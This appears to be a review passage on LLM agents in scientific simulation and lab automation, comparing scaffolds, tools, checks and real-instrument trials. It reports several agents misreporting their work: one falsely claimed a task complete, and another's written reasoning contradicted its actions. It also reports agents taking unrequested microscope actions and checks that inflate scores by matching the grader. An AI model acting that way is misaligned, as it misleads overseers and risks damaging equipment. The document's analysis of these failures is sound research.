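Missing knowledge explains few of the failures in molecular dynamics. *MDGYM* includes 160 multiple-choice questions about decisions that its tasks require, such as how thick to make the box for a two-dimensional simulation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 answered 90% correctly, DeepSeek V4 Pro 88% and Qwen 3.8 27B 80%, yet Qwen solved only 8% of the easy tasks with OpenHands. The questions overstate usable knowledge, because picking the right option from a list is easier than remembering it during a task. In other fields,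 however, Ríos-García and colleagues found that two of their three models largely lacked the knowledge needed to plan syntheses or interpret spectra.

In a task on the compound 6-bromoindole, agents made an error that a check could have caught. They had to match each signal in a spectrum to a hydrogen atom. The analysis software automatically merged two nearly overlapping signals, at 7.37 and 7.40 on the spectrum's scale, but showed them separately in the list of peaks above the spectrum. *OSWorld-Science* reports that all five agents that opened the spectrum left the two signals merged in their answers. Four of them submitted with at least 44 of their 100 steps unused.

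Agents sometimes ran checks that could not have revealed their errors. Claude Opus 5 misread how some of the bonds point in space when it reconstructed a large ring-shaped molecule from a drawing. It then converted its structure to another file format and back, and recomputed the formula. Both checks were consistent with its answer, but the conversions had preserved the mistake. In a mapping task, Claude Fable 5.1 aligned a radar image with an optical one by matching four points. It measured an average error of 2.8 pixels at those same points, but the error at 104 other points was 216 pixels.

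Agents also sometimes ignore results that give them the evidence they need. In one run by Ríos-García and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed an isopropyl ester as the structure of an unknown compound. The predicted spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured one had a signal from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, on the grounds that simulated spectra can be wrong. The same kind of error occurred in Crucible, where the agent ranked a compound first even though its tool had ruled that compound out.

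Persisting with a failed method can make an error worse. On a task that used a program for examining tissue samples, Claude Opus 5 tried to install an extension by copying it into a folder. At step 19, the program's menu showed that the installation had not worked. The agent kept repeating the method, restarted the program nine times, and reached the 100-step limit without producing anything. GPT-6 Astra installed the extension through the program itself, confirmed that it appeared in the menu, and finished in 31 steps.

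These faults call for different remedies. A manual or a worked example can supply missing knowledge, but it would not have helped the agent that had already ruled out its own answer. A compulsory check helps only if a wrong answer could fail it. When an agent overrides a failed check, the scaffold has to block the submission or refer it to a person. None of these studies measures how often each of the three faults occurs, so it is unclear which remedy would help most.

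### When the written reasoning is wrong

An agent's record is reliable evidence of which commands it ran and what they returned, but much weaker evidence of why it chose them. Ríos-García and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 obtained a list of 20 molecules with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂, one of which was the correct answer. The model wrote that it was "looking back at the isomers list" to focus on methyl esters, then simulated the spectrum of methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate. That compound has the formula C₁₆H₁₂O₂, so it cannot have come from the list.

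An agent can give a false account of its work for many steps. In a speech-analysis task in *OSWorld-Science*, MiniMax-M3 opened a code editor by mistake. The editor stayed on the screen from step 41 to step 67, while the agent described labelling the recording and saving the file. The agent then reported that the task was complete.

An agent can also correct itself without mentioning it. In another run by Ríos-García and colleagues, GPT-4o mistook a folder for the file that describes the forces between silicon atoms. The graph doesn't show the agent revising this belief, and the paper uses the run as an example of an agent that never changes its views. But a later command in the same record used the correct file inside the folder.

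Some models' records contain little explanation to analyse. The GPT models in *OSWorld-Science* gave an explanation in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 91% for one of the Qwen models. *OSWorld-Science* found that the amount of explanation did not predict success after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. If an agent doesn't act on a warning and doesn't explain why, its record may not show whether it missed the warning or dismissed it.

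Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares written reasoning to a phone call with a fitness trainer, in which the client can make sounds of effort without exercising and the trainer cannot tell. Science News cites research by Kambhampati and others in which models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps still reached correct answers. Changing a tool's result and running the task again tests more directly whether that result influenced the agent. If the agent gives the same answer when the tool returns the opposite finding, it probably did not rely on the tool, even if it wrote that it did.

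## Controlled comparisons of models, tools and checks

An agent's record may show that it ignored a warning, but not whether a stronger base model, another tool or a compulsory check would have prevented the error. To find out, researchers can change one of these and keep everything else the same. Isolating one change is hard because a new scaffold usually comes with its own prompts, tools and checks.

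### With and without tools

In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) built an agent with 29 tools, some of them improved versions of ChemCrow's, and compared it with the same language models without tools. Both models are now far behind the best current models, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern is still useful.

| Questions | GPT-4o, without and with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without and with tools |
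|---|---|---|
| Name a molecule from its structure | 0% → 70% | 2% → 70% |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 12% → 78% | 22% → 80% |
| Propose reactants for a product | 0% → 42% | 0% → 42% |
| School and college exam questions | 80.5% → 71.0% | 76.7% → 70.0% |
| College calculations | 60.7% → 60.1% | 60.7% → 65.9% |
| Graduate exam questions | 40.5% → 33.8% | 52.3% → 45.9% |

Tools helped greatly on the specialised tasks and mostly lowered scores on the exam questions. Some of the losses were small in absolute terms; with tools, for example, GPT-4o answered about seven fewer of the 70 school and college questions correctly. But ChemCrow also scored below the plain models on all three exam sets, whichever model it used, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

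A chemist then examined the failures of the GPT-4o version. On the specialised tasks, more than 99% of the 102 errors came from the tools, mainly from wrong predictions by neural networks. On the school and college questions, more than 90% of the 64 errors were mistakes in reasoning, such as choosing the wrong option after a correct analysis. Yu and colleagues suspect that selecting tools and reading their output distracts the model from the question. Their comparison can't isolate this effect, because the agent also had a longer prompt and worked in a loop of thoughts and actions.

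In Crucible, the benchmark of 1,078 chemistry tasks, every model scored higher with tools. Liu and colleagues reran all 14 models with tool calls disabled, and the score of GLM-5.3, the best model with tools, fell from 0.545 to 0.239. The other 13 models scored between 0.302 and 0.540 with tools and between 0.129 and 0.242 without them.

Part of this loss is automatic. An agent without tools can't run any experiments, so it scores 0 on the 50 optimisation tasks, and it can't produce the files that the 20 molecular-dynamics tasks require. But GLM-5.3 had earned only a small part of its score on those tasks:

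(50 × 0.333 + 20 × 0.590) / 1,078 = 0.026.

The remaining 0.28 of its loss came from tasks that a model can at least attempt from memory, such as estimating a reaction energy.

Both results can be true because the questions differ. Exam questions mostly test knowledge the model already has, so tools add little and can interfere. Crucible's tasks require the model to calculate or look up energies, routes and structures, as do the specialised tasks of Yu and colleagues, where tools also helped. Crucible has no exam questions, so it doesn't show whether tools still make current models worse at answering them.

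Tools narrowed the gap between models in one study and widened it in another. With tools, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost identical scores on Yu and colleagues' specialised tasks, while the models in Crucible drew further apart. The likely reason is that Yu and colleagues' tasks needed little more than a call to the right tool, so the tool's accuracy determined the score. Crucible's agents had to choose methods, ration computing time and interpret results. Gemma-4-26B had the lowest score without tools (0.129) but overtook five other models with them.

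### Specialised scaffolds on the same base model

Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues compared El Agente Quntur with Claude Code on their 17 quantum-chemistry exercises. Both used Claude Opus 4.5 and attempted each exercise five times. Experts graded the planning, molecular geometry, calculations and analysis. Quntur averaged 90.5 out of 100 and Claude Code 61.7. Quntur also used fewer tokens, averaging 28.3 million compared with 110.4 million.

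Claude Code could write valid input files, but it often calculated the wrong quantity. One exercise asked for chemical shifts, which describe where a molecule's signals appear in a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum. The program calculates the shielding σ of each atom's nucleus, and the shift is

δ = σ(reference compound) − σ(sample).

For example, shieldings of 31.8 and 24.5 parts per million give a shift of 7.3. In four of its five runs, Claude Code left out at least one of the reference calculations it needed. In another exercise, all five runs calculated the rate of an ordinary electronic transition, although the question was about fluorescence that depends on the molecule's vibrations.

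Quntur's developers wrote the marking rubrics, and members of their team ran and graded the tests, so the size of the 29-point gap deserves some caution. The gap is probably real, since whether a reference calculation is missing does not depend on the grader's opinion. Limited reasoning time also does not explain it, because two Claude Code runs used a higher reasoning setting and did no better.

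Quntur and Claude Code used the same base model but differed in nearly everything else. Quntur had 58 specialised agents, 34 tools and a procedure for searching the software manual and the scientific literature. Claude Code had basic instructions for the quantum-chemistry program ORCA and could search the web, but had no specialised chemistry guidance. Quntur's guidance might have helped Claude Code just as much without the 58 agents. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues do not claim that the hierarchy of agents is always necessary.

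*LatticeMind* (Vegh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made the parts of a scaffold easier to separate. Its agent runs DFT calculations on solids in linked stages. To find a material's density of states, which is the number of electron states at each energy, the DFT program first calculates the electron density and saves it to a file that a second calculation must read. The agent writes a "workflow contract" that lists the stages, the files that pass between them and the checks for each stage. Before the DFT program starts, ordinary code checks the input files against the contract and the program's rules, and returns any errors to the agent to fix.

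LatticeMind passed all 44 test cases with each of three fairly small models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6), which attempted each case once. For 44 successes in 44 independent attempts, the exact two-sided 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 92% to 100% (0.025^(1/44) = 0.92). Pooling the three models into 132 attempts would make the interval too narrow, because they all attempted the same 44 cases.

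To see which parts mattered, Vegh and colleagues built the agent up step by step with GPT-5.4-mini and ran each version three times on 23 of the cases.

| Version | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0% |
| With the software's documentation | 1.4% |
| With a workflow contract as well | 58.0% |
| With checks before the solver starts | 79.7% |
| With repair of the errors found (full agent) | 100% |

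The check rejects bad files and also converts some misnamed settings into the names that the program accepts. These conversions may explain why the pass rate rose from 58.0% to 79.7%, since rejecting files alone could not raise it.

The measured effect of each part depends on the order in which the researchers add the parts. The contract added 57 percentage points during the build-up, but removing it from the finished agent subtracted only 13, because the checks and repairs caught many of the same errors. Another version repaired errors only after the solver had failed. It passed 71.0% of runs and used about twice as many tokens per success as the full agent.

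The 0% for the language model alone is a poor guide to what a general coding agent would achieve, because that version could not repair its errors. The agent that reached 71.0% is a fairer baseline, but Vegh and colleagues built it themselves and did not test an established coding agent.

### Evidence for the base model

In other comparisons, the scaffold made little difference. *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* (2025) introduced Corral, a set of test environments covering molecular dynamics, machine learning, catalysis and spectroscopy. The choice between a written loop of thoughts and actions and structured tool calls had little effect on the agents' results. How closely the tool descriptions matched the task mattered more. In the larger follow-up by Ríos-García and colleagues, the scaffold again explained very little of the variation in success.

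*MDGYM* found a similar result for complete coding agents when it ran eight models in each of three agents on 50 of the harder molecular-simulation tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each solved five to eight tasks in every agent, while the two weakest models solved none. Models did not consistently do best in their own company's agent. However, with so few tasks solved, a modest difference between agents would be hard to detect.

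All these scaffolds are general-purpose, so the results are weak evidence about scaffolds that contain expert knowledge or physical checks. In other fields, even the choice between simple loops can affect performance. On 15 customer-service tasks, GPT-4o had four more successes with structured tool calls than with the written loop, according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026).

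Changing only the base model can have a large effect. For example, GPT-5.2 meshed obstacles that MiniMax-M2.1 had left out. Strong models in general coding agents can also write difficult simulation software without a specialised scaffold. *GPUPhysBench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) set 50 tasks that required programs for graphics processors, covering fluids, deformable solids and granular materials. Agents had 30 minutes to write a single operation or an hour to write a complete simulator, and they could not see the reference programs or the hidden test inputs.

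Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed every correctness test. The other four combinations of model and agent passed between 52% and 88% of them. Each model ran in a different agent, so the agents may account for some of these differences.

The instructions specified the equations, the numerical method, the boundary conditions and the convergence criteria. Sun and colleagues point out that the tasks therefore test whether an agent can implement a method, not whether it can choose one. Claude Code, running the older Claude Opus 4.5, failed at such choices in Quntur's exercises. The programs written for Sun and colleagues' tasks were also slow by expert standards. Only 22% of Claude Opus 5's programs reached 90% of the reference program's speed, and 17 of the 50 took at least twice as long.

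### What simulation agents need beyond a general scaffold

In September 2026, Shi and Zhang asked which parts of a specialised simulation agent are still worth building. They ran four general coding agents and compared their scores with those that the developers of specialised agents had published. On FoamBench's 110 basic cases, the results were:

| Agent and base model | Cases passed |
|---|---|
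| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 102 |
| CodeWhale, DeepSeek V4 | 98 |
| Foam-Agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (published result) | 97 |
| OpenCode, Qwen3.5-Plus | 85 |

On five smaller sets of tasks, the best general agent matched or beat the specialised one.

The FoamBench comparison is uneven in two ways. Foam-Agent's result comes from a much older model, so newer models may account for much of the general agents' lead, as Shi and Zhang acknowledge. But Foam-Agent's 97 cases only had to run, while the general agents' cases also had to match the reference solution. In an earlier test with a similarly strict standard, Foam-Agent succeeded on 37 cases. A fair comparison would run Foam-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 and score it the same way as the general agents.

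Shi and Zhang's own experiments are easier to interpret because they changed one part of Claude Code's set-up at a time. Their tutorial test showed a gain of 17 cases on FoamBench. Telling the agent to reflect on its files before starting the solver made no difference, with 106 successes either way. They conclude that general agents already plan and repair well enough, and that engineers should focus on supplying domain knowledge.

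That conclusion applies better to variants of tutorials than to unfamiliar problems. The result on reflection is also weaker than it looks, because the standard prompt already included an instruction to compare the request with the tutorial item by item before writing any file. This may have left little for the extra instruction to improve. Shi and Zhang still see a role for specialised agents where the work needs software that a general agent can't access, where people and agents share a job, or where a small model is needed to keep costs down.

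### Scaffolds that make up for a weakness

The same scaffold can help one model and not another. *DFT-Agent Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 with two scaffolds for DFT calculations on solids. One was a simple loop with four general tools. The other added specialised tools, checks on the input files, written guidance, a helper for calculations that did not converge, and a final verifier.

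The hardest task was to calculate a crystal's elastic constants, which measure its stiffness. The agent deforms the crystal slightly in several directions, calculates the stress each time, and fits the slope of stress against deformation. In the simple loop, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.18 out of 1 because its fitting code repeatedly reversed the sign of the stress. Its constants had the right size but the wrong sign. A crystal with those constants would push itself further out of shape when deformed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.40 with the larger scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 did not make this sign error and scored 0.62 with the simple loop and 0.59 with the larger scaffold.

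On other tasks, the scaffold helped both models or had no room to help. Both gained 0.17 on finding the relaxed structure of magnetic materials, while scores on the same task for ordinary materials were already above 0.9. When the researchers fixed the software and reran 100 tasks, the larger scaffold raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.88. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 0.88 with the larger scaffold, so the scaffold closed the gap between the models on these tasks.

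Liu, Yang and colleagues changed the whole scaffold at once, so they can't tell which part helped. They tested one part separately, a store of lessons from earlier runs, and found no detectable benefit in 21 paired tasks. Single results are also noisy, because repeated attempts at the same task with the same set-up typically differed by about 0.15, more than many of the gains.

This helps reconcile the earlier findings. Two simple loops give a model much the same information, so swapping them changes little. A scaffold makes a large difference when it supplies a fact, procedure or check that the model lacks, and the benefit shrinks when a newer model no longer needs that help.

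### Skills and repair in EasyFoam

Yin and colleagues tested their fluid-dynamics agent EasyFoam on 63 FoamBench tasks, removing parts of it one after another while keeping the same base model. The agent has skills for planning, meshing, writing files and diagnosing faults, and its targeted repair redoes the work from the earliest faulty stage.

| Version | Completed | Numerically sound | Right quantity of interest | Accepted |
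|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills or repair | 49 | 44 | 23 | 23 (36.5%) |
| Skills only | 51 | 43 | 32 | 31 (49.2%) |
| Skills, and retrying the whole case | 57 | 46 | 33 | 32 (50.8%) |
| Skills and targeted repair | 63 | 53 | 37 | 35 (55.6%) |

With the skills, about as many simulations finished, but nine more gave the right quantity of interest. This fits Shi and Zhang's finding that domain knowledge matters. Repair, by contrast, let 12 more simulations finish, but only four more passed every check, a difference that could be due to chance. These tasks were also easier than average for EasyFoam, which had 41.3% of its results accepted across all 126 tasks.

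In a second experiment, EasyFoam revised its own skills. A language model read the records of earlier tasks and proposed new instructions. The researchers tested each proposal on separate tasks and gave it a reward,

reward = a × E + b × N + c × Q,

where E, N and Q are the same three yes-or-no answers as in the acceptance rate. The weights a, b and c add up to 1, with c the largest. A proposal replaced the old skills only if it raised the average reward after a penalty for any family of tasks that got worse.

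On 57 tasks that played no part in this process, the new skills raised the acceptance rate from 31.6% to 47.4%.

| Result | FoamBench (32 tasks) | ExtFoamBench (25 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 30 → 32 | 15 → 22 |
| Numerically sound | 23 → 32 | 10 → 18 |
| Right quantity of interest | 20 → 22 | 2 → 5 |
| Accepted | 16 → 22 | 2 → 5 |

The model's weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from the instructions. It carried over to the harder ExtFoamBench set, although 20 of the 25 results there still failed.

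One new instruction was for the agent to check whether it had recorded data often enough. In a simulation of a fluid heated from below, the heat entering and leaving did not seem to balance. The agent noticed that it had recorded the heat flow only every 50 seconds, so it resumed the run and took a sample every second. Yin and colleagues calculated an imbalance of 0.6% using all the new samples, but it would have been 1.6% using only every fiftieth one. Without this check, the agent might have changed the simulation to correct an error that came mostly from the sampling.

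### Checks on urban wind results

WindPilot, Qu and colleagues' urban-wind agent, checks both the simulation's actual settings and the reported numbers. When these automatic checks pass, the same language model reviews whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

WindPilot raised the number of tasks with numerical credit from 6 to 17 out of 30. It also reduced the average number of steps from 130 to 105, even though the agent had to respond to the checks. Token use fell by 13%, but the agent did not necessarily use less computing, because some feedback led it to repeat its simulations.

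Qu and colleagues added the new parts in groups. An isolated workspace and a prompt that restated the task's requirements did not help, leaving the average score at about 62 out of 100. Adding the checks, the review and a guard against overlong commands raised it to 70.5, and further checks raised it to 72.5. Checking the requirements probably helped, but the researchers did not test the checks separately from the other additions.

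Most of the gain came from the 13 tasks about incoming wind and other boundary conditions, where the number that earned numerical credit rose from zero to eight. On the 16 tasks that simulate flow around buildings, that number rose only from six to eight, and the average score rose slightly, from 67.4 to 68.6.

The reviewing model approved the work in only nine of its 57 reviews. Each task allowed at most two reviews, so at least 21 of the 30 answers went to the grader without approval. An engineer could treat a missing approval as a warning, but Qu and colleagues did not test how well it predicts a wrong result.

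### When a check resembles the grader

A check can raise an agent's score by improving the result or by fitting the answer more closely to the grading criteria. The risk of the second is greatest when the same team writes the check and the grading program. EasyFoam, for example, checks its work on the same three questions that its benchmark scores. WindPilot checks for complete files and traceable numbers, which earn points under UrbanWind's scoring. LatticeMind's checks and its grader both require correct links between stages.

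Hidden reference values help separate the two effects because an agent can't check its answer against them. With EasyFoam's revised skills, six more FoamBench results were accepted, but the number with the right quantity of interest rose by only two. Before the revision, four results had the right quantity but failed another check, and afterwards none did. Most of the net gain therefore came from meeting the other requirements. On ExtFoamBench, the net gain of three accepted results came entirely from more right answers.

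One of EasyFoam's repairs changed only the format of a simulation's output. A shallow-water simulation had reached its end time, but the checking program could not confirm that the run was complete because the solver had indented the lines that reported the time. The agent reformatted the output and ran the case again with the same inputs and mesh.

Of the 101 distinct errors that WindPilot's checks detected, 62 were missing or unreadable files. In a task on heated air, the review also found that a boundary condition contradicted the instructions, and the agent corrected it and repeated all three simulations. The agent scored 85 on this task, compared with 60 for the plain agent. The 25 extra points were for raw evidence and for numbers that a program could recompute, but the agent earned none of the 15 points for agreement with the hidden reference.

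Checks that resemble the grader's criteria can still be useful, because an engineer can't use a file that won't open, and a number that nobody can trace is hard to trust. But they improve documentation, and a single score can make that look like better accuracy. A better test would score the agent against data its developers had not used in designing the checks, such as wind-tunnel measurements or another team's reference cases.

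The grader can also be wrong. In *DFT-Agent Bench*, the reference structure for cobalt oxide contained a distortion caused by a known weakness of the standard density functional. A common correction removes the distortion. The agent had good physical reasons to refuse to submit the distorted structure, but it scored zero. Developers who tuned their checks to that grader would have taught the agent to submit the wrong structure.

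## Evidence from laboratories and working use

An agent can rerun a failed simulation from the same files, but a laboratory can't be reset so easily. Reagents run out or age, instruments drift, and damaged samples can't be restored. The review *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) concludes that automated laboratories fail more often because their decisions become unreliable under such conditions than because they choose a slightly poor next experiment. Its examples include clogged dispensers and mixtures that set too early.

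Each repeat of a laboratory experiment uses material and instrument time. *ChemWorld* (2026) points out that software stand-ins are cheaper and easier to repeat, so for Crucible, Liu and colleagues used a robot simulator and previously measured yields. Evidence from real instruments often comes from only a few runs, such as ChemCrow's four robot syntheses.

### An atomic force microscope

An atomic force microscope maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on 100 tasks using a real microscope. A planner passed each job to one of two agents, one that wrote code to control the microscope and one that analysed the images. Each model attempted every task three times.

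GPT-4o did best and failed 29% of its 300 attempts. By the paper's stricter measure, success on all three attempts at a task, it succeeded on 65% of the tasks. That figure would have been about 36% (0.71³) if all the tasks had been equally hard, so GPT-4o's repeated attempts at a task usually had the same outcome. However, the researchers had set the temperature to zero, which makes repeated attempts more alike. The wording of a request also affected the results, and more detailed requests worked better.

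GPT-4o succeeded 88.3% of the time on tasks that relied only on the instrument's documentation, 56.7% on calculations and 33.3% on image analysis. These rates appear to count individual attempts rather than tasks, because 56.7% of the ten calculation tasks is not a whole number. On tasks that combined documentation with analysis, GPT-4o succeeded 23.3% of the time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten the other models in earlier tests of materials-science questions, but it failed 51.6% of its attempts in the microscopy tests by Mandal and colleagues. They conclude that knowledge of a subject does not translate into experimental ability. Their error analysis supports a narrower conclusion, because more than half of Claude's failures came from sending a job to the wrong agent, which is a mistake in using the scaffold rather than in microscopy. Most of GPT-4o's failures were faulty code. All four models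 are now old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current agents.

The models also took actions that nobody had requested, which the researchers call "sleepwalking". GPT-4o, for example, moved the tip when told only to change the cantilever. Moving the tip unnecessarily can damage it or the sample, whereas an extra step in a simulation may only waste time. The researchers withheld the documentation for sensitive operations such as laser alignment and left those to trained people.

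### Repairs that the agent could not make

A scanning tunnelling microscope can image single atoms by measuring a tiny electric current between a sharp tip and a surface. Before measuring, the operator often has to condition the tip by pressing it into the surface or applying voltage pulses. Nobody can see the tip's last few atoms, and the same action may sharpen or spoil the tip. In one run, an agent applied two identical 5-volt pulses, and the first left the tip with several points while the second sharpened it.

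In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught an agent a procedure on a working microscope, then let it work from a single prompt. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent restored a deliberately spoiled tip in 70.8 minutes. With Claude Opus 5, it succeeded in 116 minutes even though the motor that moves the tip across the sample had jammed, which the prompt mentioned. GPT-5.4-mini failed with the same prompt. An expert checked the final images instead of relying on the agents' reports.

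Other runs depended on people:

- The researchers bent a tip and did not tell the agent. It first reported success, which the operator rejected. After trying every procedure it had, it stopped without recognising that the tip was bent. The operator then failed to restore the tip fully too, so the agent may not have had enough information to identify the fault.
- With a new, straight tip, the agent worked for 222 minutes and found no clean area to image. The operator turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, which the software cannot do. The agent then finished in 29 minutes.
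- When the motor first jammed, the agent did not know. It guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and increased its travel commands. The operator explained the jam and raised the motor's voltage, a setting that was off limits to the agent for safety reasons. The next 6,000 motor steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres, but the agent eventually delivered a good tip.

The run with the straight tip could count as a failure after 222 minutes, a success after 29 minutes, or a success after 251 minutes with one human repair. A laboratory could learn what to expect only from the last description. Cheng and colleagues carried out a few runs under different conditions, so their results do not give a success rate.

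### Operating instruments and interpreting data

*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares ten combinations of a model and a coding agent on 37 physics experiments, rebuilt as virtual instruments that mostly replay recorded data. Each combination attempted every experiment five times, and a language model marked the results.

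The agents met 70–83% of the criteria for measurement, such as setting up a sweep of voltages, but only 28–46% of those for analysis, such as extracting a transition temperature. Their analysis improved when they skipped the measurement and received clean data, with Claude Opus 4.6 rising from 46% to 79%. The agents may have analysed the data badly because the session was long, or they may have collected bad data. The test can't separate these causes because it changed both at once.

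*EmbodiedLab* (2026) seems to show the opposite pattern. Six agents, including one with GPT-6 Astra, solved 96–100% of 27 tasks when they received the readings, but only 0–48% when they had to operate the bench. The controls probably explain much of the difference from the physics experiments, where agents could set a virtual magnet by typing a number. In *EmbodiedLab*, agents had to use a robot and rely on camera images. An agent that does well with typed commands may therefore still fail at a physical bench.

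The virtual instruments also leave out drift, hysteresis (a response that depends on what happened earlier) and the time each action takes, so an agent isn't penalized for choosing a slow measurement when a fast one would do.

Small error rates add up in laboratory protocols as they do in simulations. *BioAgent* (2026) reports an average success rate of 96.9% on 25 separate skills. At that rate, the product rule predicts that about 53% of runs would succeed for a 20-step protocol and 38% for a 31-step protocol. With error recovery, the agent completed 26 of 40 runs (65%) of the 20-step protocol and 21 of 40 (53%) of the 31-step protocol. One further run of the 20-step protocol completed every step but failed the final check.

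Robots also fail at simple steps. In *RoboChemGym* (2026), a real robot arm successfully weighed a solid in 41.8% of attempts, and in 32.7% when the objects were in new positions among clutter. Trained control programs, rather than a language-model planner, moved the arm, but a planner that relied on those programs would have the same failures.

Before a robot starts, someone may also have to correct the written procedure. *LabCompiler* (2026) tested how well AI systems find and repair errors in laboratory protocols. The paper's system identified the type of error 66.9% of the time and scored 46.9 out of 100 for its repairs, only about two points better on each measure than the best language model alone.

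### People in autonomous laboratories

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that makes inorganic materials, predates most language-model agents, but it shows how much human work an automated laboratory can need. According to *AI for Science in Space* (2026), the corrected paper on A-Lab reports that it made 36 of 57 target materials in 353 experiments over 17 days. People still cleaned equipment, refilled supplies and dealt with hardware faults. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the January 2026 correction revised claims about which materials were new and which syntheses had worked.

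*AI for Science in Space* distinguishes a valid experiment that does not produce the material from a bad measurement or interpretation, and from an operational failure such as a blocked line. Each calls for a different response. An agent that mistakes a blocked line for a chemical result may abandon a good recipe, while one that treats every disappointing result as a hardware fault discards useful information.

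*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a campaign in which five calculations failed, none because of the chemistry. One exceeded its two-hour limit. The other four failed because the program tried to use a graphics processor and none was available. After the third of these failures, the agent recognised a pattern and decided to stop the campaign if it happened again. It stopped after the fourth. The fault became clear later, when the operator asked for a simple calculation on water.

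In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent chose which samples to measure on a real instrument that separates mixtures and identifies molecules by mass, but it did not prepare any of the reactions. The study covers one reaction and one campaign, so it is evidence about choosing measurements rather than running a whole laboratory.

### Design studies on a supercomputer

Agents also help engineers search for better designs, where a bad decision can waste thousands of hours of computing. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026) describes MADA, a system of agents built for a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. One agent runs Cubit and PMesh, meshing programs developed at US national laboratories. Another submits and monitors simulations, and a third analyses the results and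 proposes new designs.

In one study, MADA searched for ways to keep ripples small at the boundary between two materials after a shock. In about 40 minutes, it ran 40 simulations in two rounds and improved the design score from 4.1 to 3.7, where lower is better. Its developers estimate that comparable studies typically take people days, but they did not time anyone doing one.

A second study used about 1,800 simulations to find conditions under which a heavy fluid mixes as little as possible with a lighter one. The measure of mixing was

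Q = (1/A) ∫ 4α(1 − α) dA,

where α is the share of heavy fluid at each point and A is the area of the region. Q is 0 when the fluids are fully separate and 1 when they are mixed half and half everywhere.

After 200 initial runs, MADA picked the two best designs, which started with different ripple patterns. It proposed refining both and also testing them with their ripple patterns swapped and their other settings unchanged. One of these swaps gave the best result, 0.0179, in 60 runs. Refining the original designs took 1,420 runs and reached 0.0202 and 0.0204. A person approved each follow-on study before it started. Menon and colleagues had added these approvals because earlier, fully autonomous versions wasted computing time on badly planned runs.

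The swap was a useful idea, and the campaign is good evidence that an agent can manage many simulations, but it doesn't show that agents search better than standard methods. In a smaller test with a fast approximate model, MADA found the best known design in all five runs when minimising the ripples, but missed it when maximising them. The study also gives no success rate for meshing. MADA could build the meshes for the shock study with a ready-made function, so we can't tell much from these results about how it would handle an unfamiliar shape.

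### Advice on growing drug crystals

*LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (Xia, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether an agent could advise engineers on crystallisation, a common step in making medicines. Researchers at the University of Stuttgart and the drug company AstraZeneca connected GPT-4o to a proprietary simulation of the process. The agent changes one setting at a time, compares the result with the one under the original conditions, and recommends a change.

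In one of five tasks, a user wanted crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres. Without the simulation, GPT-4o suggested cooling more slowly. The agent simulated two cooling rates, found that the faster one gave larger crystals, and recommended cooling even faster. The simulation made the advice more specific, but the published answer doesn't give a cooling rate that would produce crystals of that size.

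Two senior specialists rated the agent's work 4.1 out of 5 for correctness and 4.2 for helpfulness, and rated the versions without simulation below 3. "Correctness" meant agreement with the specialists' own experience, so a true but surprising answer could get a low rating. The ratings also come from only five tasks, and AstraZeneca employees helped write the study.

In their annotations, the specialists judged 94% of the agent's 17 simulations appropriate, but the agent ran only 64% of the simulations they considered necessary, a weakness that the ratings do not show. These figures imply that it ran about 16 of 25 necessary simulations and missed the other nine. Xia and colleagues present the system as decision support and leave the final judgement to the user. They did not test its recommendations in a factory or measure how much time engineers saved.

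### Hours saved and hours spent on repairs

Independent field data on agents in chemistry and engineering are scarce. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but that figure does not measure how many staff hours each useful result takes. Du, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment automation agents*, demonstrated an agent at an X-ray imaging facility, but a demonstration does not measure how often ordinary users get a correct result.

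A useful field study would have to include every job that users gave the agent, including those they abandoned. For each job, it would record:

- the time people spent writing the request, preparing samples, supervising and checking
- every human intervention, with its cause and duration
- materials used, instrument time and any damage
- whether a failure came from the science, the measurement or the equipment
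- whether someone without a stake in the agent confirmed the result

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* lists part of this as future work: a single log of sample preparation, instrument use, the agent's choices and human interventions. The study would also need similar jobs done without the agent. Jobs should preferably be assigned at random to be done with or without it, because users may otherwise give the agent only the easy ones.

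Suppose a person who does a job by hand needs h hours. With an agent, the person spends c hours on the request, supervision and checking. The agent succeeds with probability s. After a failure, the person spends r hours finding out what went wrong and then does the job by hand. The average saving per job is

hours saved = h − c − (1 − s)(r + h).

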